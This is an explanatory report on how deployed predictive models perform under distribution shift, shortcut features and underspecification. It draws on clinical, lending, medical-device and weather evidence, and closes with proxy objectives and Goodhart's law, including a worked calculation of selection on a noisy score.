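If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can estimate a model's new accuracy from old cases. They give each old case a weight of Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that have become more common count for more. This is importance weighting. In the covariate example, each common case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rare case a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5:

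0.9 × 0.56 × 95% + 0.1 × 5 × 70% ≈ 82.5%

That answer is correct, and nobody had to wait for new outcomes to get it. Developers can also use the same weights in training to fit a model to the cases it will handle.

The method requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to be the same in P and Q, as Mohri assumes in the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*. It also requires every kind of input in Q to occur in P, because the weight Q(x)/P(x) is undefined where P(x) is zero. A hospital that has never treated children, for example, has no past cases to weight more heavily when it opens a children's ward.

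Having only a few rare cases in the old data is not much better than having none. With 1,000 old cases in the example, the 100 rare ones carry half the total weight. By the usual rule of thumb, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 360 unweighted cases.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to notice. Leest and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service, using real data from the service. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that are correct with the share of actual departures the model catches. In one test they changed the mix of customers to include more inactive ones. In another they imitated a database fault by setting the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero. They also tried optimal transport, a method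 that pairs new cases with old ones and assumes the outcomes have not changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked very well when customers really were less active. After the fault, many customers with a recorded zero were still listening to music as usual, so a zero no longer meant what it had in the old data. The method gave extra weight to past customers who really had been inactive, and its estimate was worse than if the team had assumed nothing had changed. Optimal transport did well only when the fault caused the shift. To choose between the methods, operators have to know what caused the shift, which they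 cannot tell from the recorded inputs alone.

### Shortcuts

A model can score well by relying on a shortcut feature, an input that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a good predictor in the training photographs. But the program was supposed to help doctors judge which lesions were cancerous, so in use it would see lesions they had not yet marked.

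Language models have used shortcuts too. One standard task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In a common training set, the second sentence tends to follow when the two share many words, so a model can do well by measuring the overlap. Such a model will wrongly conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge", because the two sentences use the same words.

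Testing on held-out data from the same source cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. The surgical ink carried real information about what the doctors had seen, so a program that ignored it would have scored lower on the test, and a developer who chose the highest-scoring program would have chosen one that used the ink.

### Equal scores, different models

In other cases, a model that uses a shortcut and one that does not score equally well on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data.

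The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so early data can't show which is right, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 48% in the second. In the researchers' simulations, some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

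They found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated photographs. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease likewise differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

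The team also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and all scored about the same on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing of a test is a possible shortcut because it can reflect a doctor's worry, as with the lactate orders in the sepsis example. Performance fell on the altered records, more for some versions than for others. Two versions that differed only in their seed both changed some decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so unlike the skin-cancer program, this model had gained nothing from that part of its shortcut.

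Newer models still have this problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) studied language models trained further for particular tasks and found that the seed affected both overall scores and answers to individual questions. To show how these effects can differ, it gives the example of two versions that are each 60% accurate but overlap on only 20% of their predictions. If that means correct predictions, it is the smallest overlap possible. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that because the seed alone can change a score, medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they claim that one model beats another. For the same reason, a hospital that retrains its model should repeat its tests under changed conditions, even if the training data and procedure are the same.

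### Do current models hold up?

The early evidence was discouraging. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it. The ResNet-50 copies scored 25.9% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Models also performed much worse under many of the shifts in WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, such as differences between tissue slides from different hospitals.

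These tests are less informative about recent models, partly because training sets have grown. ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness, adds distortions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, show that the huge image collections used to train newer models already contain similarly distorted images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar images well, or only that it saw similar distortions in training.

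Li and colleagues designed six image distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One strong model sorted clean photographs into 16 categories with 99.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% when the team altered the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and to 24.6% when they covered the photographs with patches of other images. Training on the distortions raised accuracy on the patched photographs to 67.4%, so the pictures still contained enough information to do much better. People found the distortions hard too. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. A large fall in accuracy can therefore result from a very hard test as well as from a fragile model.

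Ordinary image distortions now usually do little damage. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested fairly small, publicly downloadable vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On one set of questions, roughly 65% to 90% of the mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one point. But the worst distortion of any strength lowered each model's accuracy by between 26 and 34 points, and it was hard to guess by eye which distortions would be harmful. Severely darkening the images lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Flipping the images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at full strength. Someone who tried only a few distortions could easily have missed the damaging ones.

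*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports clear drops in performance for ten vision-language models on photographs of common objects. However, the researchers kept only photographs in which other models that match images with words had trouble recognising the object, so similar models were bound to do worse on them. The result shows that hard cases exist among everyday pictures, but not how often a user would come across one.

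The losses are smaller for tabular data, which is closer to what hospitals and banks use. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pre-trained models that need only a set of examples to make predictions about a new table. The reported drops in AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The smallest were for predicting who votes in the American South from data on other regions, and the largest were for predicting high blood lead levels in children across levels of household poverty. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better after the shift.

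The third task, predicting whether borrowers will repay, is meant to represent label shift. Label shift alone should not change the AUROC, so the drop on this task suggests that something else also changed, or that the drop is partly due to chance, since the unshifted test set had only 278 borrowers. The paper also states that every model got worse on every task, but its own breakdown includes a few slight improvements.

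For language models, the inputs are whatever people type. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small language models on requests from one period, user group or place, and tested them on requests from another. A separate language model then judged their answers against those of the same base models trained on requests from the test setting. The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups.

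The paper's summary calls the 73% a performance drop, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in accuracy. The figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, and a model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose all of them. The experiment is good evidence that training on the right users' requests helps a small model, but it does not measure how much worse the answers were.

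Scores can also fall over time because the task gets harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, give the example of American school yearbook portraits, in which boys and girls became harder for a program to tell apart over the decades. They therefore divide an old model's accuracy on a later year by the accuracy of a model trained on that year. If both score 70%, the ratio is 1, and any decline in the old model's accuracy is not due to its age.

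In one study, a model that identifies land use, such as airports and hospitals, in satellite images kept at least 60% of the newer model's accuracy for an average of 5.1 years. It could be followed for six years at most. The 60% threshold is generous, because if a newly trained model scored 70%, the old one would pass with 42%.

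## How often do deployed predictive models get worse?

The best-known figure on this subject, that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time, depends just as much on the choice of threshold. Vela, Sharp and colleagues reported it in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Nobody has measured that share for deployed models in general, though people often repeat the figure as if it described them. Existing studies cover particular hospitals, products and industries, and their results range from complete collapse to no detectable change.

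### Where the 91% comes from

Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model (a linear model, two kinds built from decision trees, and a neural network) on each of 32 sets of dated records, which gave 128 pairs of a model and a dataset. The records covered flight delays at 15 US airports, share prices of 11 large American companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

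None of these models was in use anywhere. The team ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each of which started from a random date in the records. The model learned from the year before that date and then made predictions for a later period, sometimes days and sometimes years away. The researchers compared its errors in the two periods:

relative error = mean squared error in the later period ÷ mean squared error at the time of training

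Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 1 means this error has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. When it doubles, the typical miss grows by about 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

The team saw degradation in 91% of the pairs, or 116 or 117 of the 128, but the paper doesn't give a criterion for degradation. A pair whose ratio rose only to 1.05 may have counted, or perhaps the ratio had to rise much further. Elsewhere Vela and colleagues treat a model as still accurate while its ratio is below 2, but they don't connect that limit with the 91%. Some models' errors also rose and fell with the seasons, and it is unclear how the team classed those models.

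Airports and share prices account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and therefore for 104 of the 128 pairs. Airports have airlines, holidays and storms in common, and the companies belong to the same stock market, so the study amounts to far fewer than 128 independent tests. Two of the four kinds of model also use decision trees, which predict by averaging outcomes they have already seen, so they cannot follow a share price that climbs well above anything in the training year. This may explain some of the worst results, and a developer could avoid the problem by predicting the change in price instead.

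Several models held steady, including a hospital model and a linear weather model whose errors barely changed for years. A neural network used on the same weather data did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply.

Vela and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that models "age", and that drift in the data cannot fully explain it. This is hard to accept as stated, because a fixed model's expected error changes only if the cases do. Something in the data must have changed, even if only the relation between inputs and outcomes. The team chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the outcome, but that relation can change even when the outcome varies smoothly. The contrast between the two weather models still shows that one model can depend heavily on a feature of the data that another hardly uses.

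The study supports the warning that a model trained on one year of data and then left alone will often make larger errors later, even if it did well in its first year and nothing dramatic has happened since. The study doesn't show how likely a particular hospital's or bank's model is to fail. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a guide for pathologists, makes the same point about its field, and calls degradation a risk that is neither universal nor inevitable.

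### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Medicine has the best records of deployed models, because hospitals store both the predictions and the patients' outcomes. Researchers there distinguish between a loss of discrimination and a loss of calibration. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome.

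A model can lose its calibration but keep its discrimination. Suppose a disease becomes rarer and every patient's odds of having it halve. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) now has an actual risk of 33% (1 to 2), and one with a predicted risk of 20% (1 to 4) has an actual risk of 11% (1 to 8). The patients' ranking stays the same, as it does under any label shift, but all the risk estimates are too high. A hospital that sends a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will send nurses to many patients whose actual risk is lower than that. If the disease became more common, the estimates would be too low, and staff could overlook patients who needed attention.

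To measure calibration, statisticians usually fit a line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. In the example above, b is still 1 but a has fallen to −0.69, the logarithm of one half. The number b is called the calibration slope, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a true risk of 67%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 33%.

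In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026), researchers applied an unchanged model to 152 later patients, who resembled the earlier ones in how often they had moderate-to-severe thirst and in all six of the model's inputs. The AUROC was high, at 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58 and the model overestimated risk on average. Checking only the AUROC, or only whether the patients had changed, would have missed the poor calibration.

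### What the clinical reviews found

Calibration seems to be more fragile than discrimination. In *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) screened 4,457 publications for clinical studies that had tried to protect a model against changes over time, and kept 15. All 11 studies that measured calibration found that it had got worse, but only three of the 12 that measured discrimination found a loss. Those three all used data from one hospital in Boston, and two of them dealt with a change of record-keeping system there. The most common reason the 15 studies gave for the shift was a change in how often the outcome occurred. As in the example of the rarer disease, such a change can make calibration worse without affecting the ranking.

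Guo and colleagues included a study only if its researchers had tried to correct for a shift, and researchers whose model stayed accurate had nothing to correct. Eleven out of eleven therefore can't be read as a rate of 100%. The review also found no agreement on how large a change counts as deterioration. The comparison between calibration and discrimination is more trustworthy than either count, since nine of the studies measured both.

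More recent reviews have mostly found a shortage of evidence. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) summarized 25 earlier reviews. In one of these, Silva and colleagues (2025) looked at models under changing conditions and found no study that had evaluated a model in active clinical use. In another, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) examined 75 silent trials, in which a hospital runs a model on live data without letting the results affect care. Performance often fell when models moved from old records to live data, but El Arab and colleagues do not report in how many trials.

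In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), the same group also searched for original studies. They screened 628 distinct records and kept 18, only a few of which followed a model in live or nearly live use. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier review of models that predict deterioration on hospital wards, found only two groups that had measured accuracy with the same metrics before and after launch. Without both measurements, a hospital that finds its model performing poorly can't tell whether it has got worse since launch.

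### Four models followed after release

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports those measurements for four systems in one large healthcare organisation. Staff used all four in routine care for 18 to 24 months, and nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds in that time. The table compares their results before release with those from the seventh month onward.

| System and what it predicts | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
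|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: complications within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse on both measures, though chance could account for the small fall in C's AUROC. In A and B, the calibration slope dropped to about 0.87 in the first six months, while the AUROC changed by only 0.01. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to worsen first, and that a hospital watching only the AUROC would notice the decline late. System D is an exception, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically indistinguishable from 1.

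Calibration declined as more inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the decline. This is a correlation in four systems, but it is consistent with the Boston studies, where the problems also began with record-keeping.

The study may overstate how often deployed models decline. Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been retrained or adjusted during the period, so well-maintained models were less likely to be included. Some of the measured decline could also come from alerts that worked, because an alert that prevents a transfer is counted as a false alarm.

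*From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports a similar problem in a larger deployment. A model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time, and a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct.

### Large losses, small losses and none

The largest loss in this literature was found before it could harm any patient. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past records but 0.50 on live data, which is no better than guessing. After the team looked for differences between the datasets and added clinical information, the model reached 0.85 in one silent trial and 0.91 in a second. A short trial is enough to find this kind of collapse because, unlike a slow decline, it appears on the first day of live data.

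Otles and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller decline in the performance of a University of Michigan model that predicts infections patients catch in hospital. *Mind the Performance Gap* compared the model's results on records from 2019–20 with its live results on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error, even though the second period fell during the pandemic. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, a statistically significant change. Here too, the probabilities worsened more than the ranking. Otles and colleagues traced the gap mainly to differences between the hospital's live data feed and the research database used to build the model, and found that the passing of a year contributed little.

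A model that predicts who will miss an MRI appointment declined somewhat more. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a silent test of 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The model's most informative input was the recorded reason for the appointment, and staff had changed how they filled it in. In the training years, 13% to 15% of appointments had no reason given, but by the end of the project only 5% to 6% did. But the model was weak from the start, and a clinic might not have noticed the decline.

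The performance of other models barely changed. El Arab and colleagues mention a model that Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored in live use, where its performance stayed stable as clinical conditions changed. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a statistically significant but modest drop in a model's ability to predict death among surgical patients, and differences between the new and old patients could explain part of the drop. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* (2026) reports that a model from Catalonia, which predicts which people with depression will later be diagnosed with bipolar disorder, scored 0.747 on patients from 2010–2015 and 0.741 on patients from 2016–2019.

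The longest comparison comes from public hospitals in Hong Kong. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers trained ten versions of a model, each on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The version trained on the oldest data scored 0.852 and the one trained on the newest scored 0.878. The best, at 0.881, was trained on data from 2013. Using ten-year-old data therefore lowered the score by less than 0.03. However, the tests used stored records, and the Michigan and hydronephrosis results suggest that a live data feed can reduce a model's performance more than a decade of medical change.

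These published cases show the range of what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Developers like to publish evidence that their model is stable, and independent researchers may be keener to examine a model that people already suspect.

### The Epic sepsis model

People often cite Epic's sepsis model as proof that deployed models decay. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many hospitals use, released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

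Later studies confirmed that Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies from 11 sites and found an overall figure of 0.65. Tuttle and colleagues cite individual outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

None of this shows that the model got worse. Wong and colleagues used admissions from 2018 and 2019, soon after the release, so the model performed poorly at Michigan from early on. The gap is between the company's three test sites and other hospitals, and it probably comes partly from how Epic tested the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company had evaluated the model against outcome labels that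 did not come from clinical criteria. A hospital that relied on the published figure would have got worse performance than it expected whether the model was outdated or had been badly tested, but retraining on newer data is meant for outdated models and might not have fixed a problem that came from the testing.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients, whereas the first version had fixed coefficients. Wong and colleagues followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and ran the old one in the background on the same patients. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and differences between patients cannot explain that.

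The new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The threshold score for that setting ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts. The results also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 had not switched from the old one.

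The sepsis model is also only one of Epic's products. Patel and colleagues compared what the company reported for several of them with what outside researchers found:

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
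| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index has the most outside studies, though it gets far less attention than the sepsis model. It performed almost exactly as well as promised across 542,983 hospital stays, but scored only 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients in one of the studies.

### Banks and loans

During the pandemic, unemployment rose and many borrowers were allowed to postpone mortgage payments. A model that had learned how missed payments relate to default in ordinary years could easily go wrong. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed a small group of banks, and about 35% reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*).

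The survey counted banks, so the share of models that got worse could be much higher or lower. A bank with just one faltering model among a hundred would presumably have answered yes. Banks that hadn't checked their models would probably have answered no, and damage to loan models can take months to appear because borrowers do not default at once. The survey also describes an exceptional year. If about two-thirds of banks really saw no harm even then, their models held up better than many people would have predicted, but the survey relied on the banks' own reports.

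*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) covers more ordinary years in a simulation with 1.35 million American loans. A model trained on loans made before 2010 and never updated had an average AUROC of 0.61 over the next nine years. A model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans averaged 0.66, which is still mediocre. The frozen model had only two and a half years of training data, from the middle of a financial crisis, so part of the gap may come from that data rather than from the model's age.

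### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls have an advantage over most of this evidence, which is that the regulator publishes a list of the devices it has authorised. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched that list with the recall records of the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 had been recalled at least once:

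60 ÷ 950 ≈ 6.3%

Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The 6.3% recall rate is much lower than 91%, but the two figures measure different things. A recall means that somebody found a fault and acted on it, with anything from a software correction to the removal of the product. The fault may lie in a cable or a battery, while a model that slowly loses accuracy in a hospital that never checks it will not appear in the records. The 950 devices had also been available for different lengths of time, and some of the newest will have been recalled since. The 6.3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of devices whose accuracy declined. Recalls were concentrated in the first year, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start, when better testing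 might have caught them.

### A model that kept up with the weather

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has performed well on storms that occurred after it was built. It learned from records of past weather and storms, and each new season is a public test because a storm's actual path is known within days. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares its forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well.

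This is a demanding comparison because the official forecasters are experts who can consult many models, but it doesn't measure change over time. The model could have become less accurate since an earlier season and still been ahead, or Google could have improved it in between. Early September is also around the peak of the Atlantic season, with many storms still to come.

A weather model should plausibly stay accurate for longer than a hospital one, because the physics of a storm does not depend on how staff fill in a form, and a forecast does not change the path of a hurricane. But weather models do not always last. In the Basel results, one stayed accurate for years and another did not.

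### The figures side by side

The table sets out what each of the main figures measures. None of the denominators is the number of predictive models in use.

| Source | What was counted | Denominator | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela and colleagues | Pairs of model and dataset that degraded | 128 simulated pairs | 91% | No stated threshold; mostly airports and shares |
| Guo and colleagues | Studies that found a decline | 11 for calibration, 12 for discrimination | 11 and 3 | Only studies that tried to correct a shift |
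| Kopanitsa | Unchanged models with a lower AUROC after six months | 4 deployed models | 4, by 0.02 to 0.07 | One organisation; retrained models excluded |
| Otles and colleagues | Change in AUROC in live use | 1 model, 26,864 hospital stays | From 0.778 to 0.767 | One hospital, one year |
| Patel and colleagues | Epic tools that did clearly worse than reported | 4 tools with margins of error for both figures | 3 | Compares places, not dates |
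| Wong and colleagues | AUROC of the old and new sepsis models | 227,091 hospital visits | 0.65–0.84 and 0.82–0.92 | Leaves out many early sepsis cases |
| Bank of England | Banks that reported worse model performance | Banks that answered in August 2020 | About 35% | Counts banks, not models; self-reported |
| Lee and colleagues | AI-enabled devices recalled | 950 authorised devices | 60, or 6.3% | Includes other faults; misses unnoticed decline |
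| Lowry | Accuracy of storm paths against official forecasts | Storms up to 6 September 2026 | Up to 30% better at five days | Part of one season; no comparison with earlier years |

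## What happens when the measured objective is not the real one?

The studies in the last section compared models' predictions with recorded outcomes, which can reveal that a model has become less accurate but not that it accurately predicts the wrong thing. A model that predicts the wrong thing misses the real objective from its first day, even if it meets the measured one and the data never change. The whole loss is then the specification error, U(Q) − V(Q) in the notation of the hospital example.

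### Health cost and health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a large error of this kind in American health care. Health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as specially trained nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

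The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

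Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that many Black patients have less trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are, and a hospital that checked this tool for drift every month would not have detected the problem.

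The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got it from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which is unknown when a model makes its predictions, and it never moved sick White patients up from below the cut-off. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model would not necessarily select a group that was 46.5% Black.

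To see what a better model could do, the researchers trained three new ones on the same inputs and changed only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
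| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to number of illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The number of illnesses is still a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed illnesses, but it is closer to what the programme was for.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgment had corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the places at random from patients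 with similar scores.

### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor proxy for need even before anyone tried to maximise it, but other proxies are good until people start to rely on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

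In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about machines that are part of the world they reason about. The other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal | A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players who are not especially good |
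| Extremal | Very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy directly, without changing the goal | A teacher raises students' grades, and they have learned no more than before |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | In colonial India, the story goes, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

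Several of these often occur together. The health tool is mainly a regressional case, because a hospital that selects patients with high predicted costs also selects people who find it easy to get care.

### The best of a thousand

A short calculation shows how much a regressional error costs. Suppose each candidate for a job has a true quality V and a test score U, with

U = V + error

where V and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The correlation between U and V is 0.71, so the test is quite a good one. An employer tests 1,000 candidates and hires the one with the highest score.

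The variance of U is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, which makes the winner's average score 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for the quality to expect from a score of u:

expected V = u × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of error)

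The two variances are equal here, so half of any score is quality and half is luck. The winner's V averages about 2.3.

| Candidates | Winner's U | Winner's V | V of the best candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Hiring the top scorer works much better than hiring at random, which would give an average V of 0, and testing more people still helps. But however many people are tested, the winner's score is on average twice their V, so the gap between the two grows with the number of candidates. An employer who knows the two variances can correct for this by halving the scores, but will still hire the same person.

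This relatively good result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of V but has a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are less rare, the average V of the candidates who pass falls back to that of the whole population as the required score rises.

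For example, a candidate could score 8 with a V of 4 and an error of 4, or with a V of 0 and an error of 8. With normal errors, the first combination is about nine million times as likely as the second, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. But if an error of 8 is only eight times rarer than an error of 4, the second combination is about 370 times as likely as the first, because a V of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than a V of 0. The winner is then probably an ordinary candidate with a very large error.

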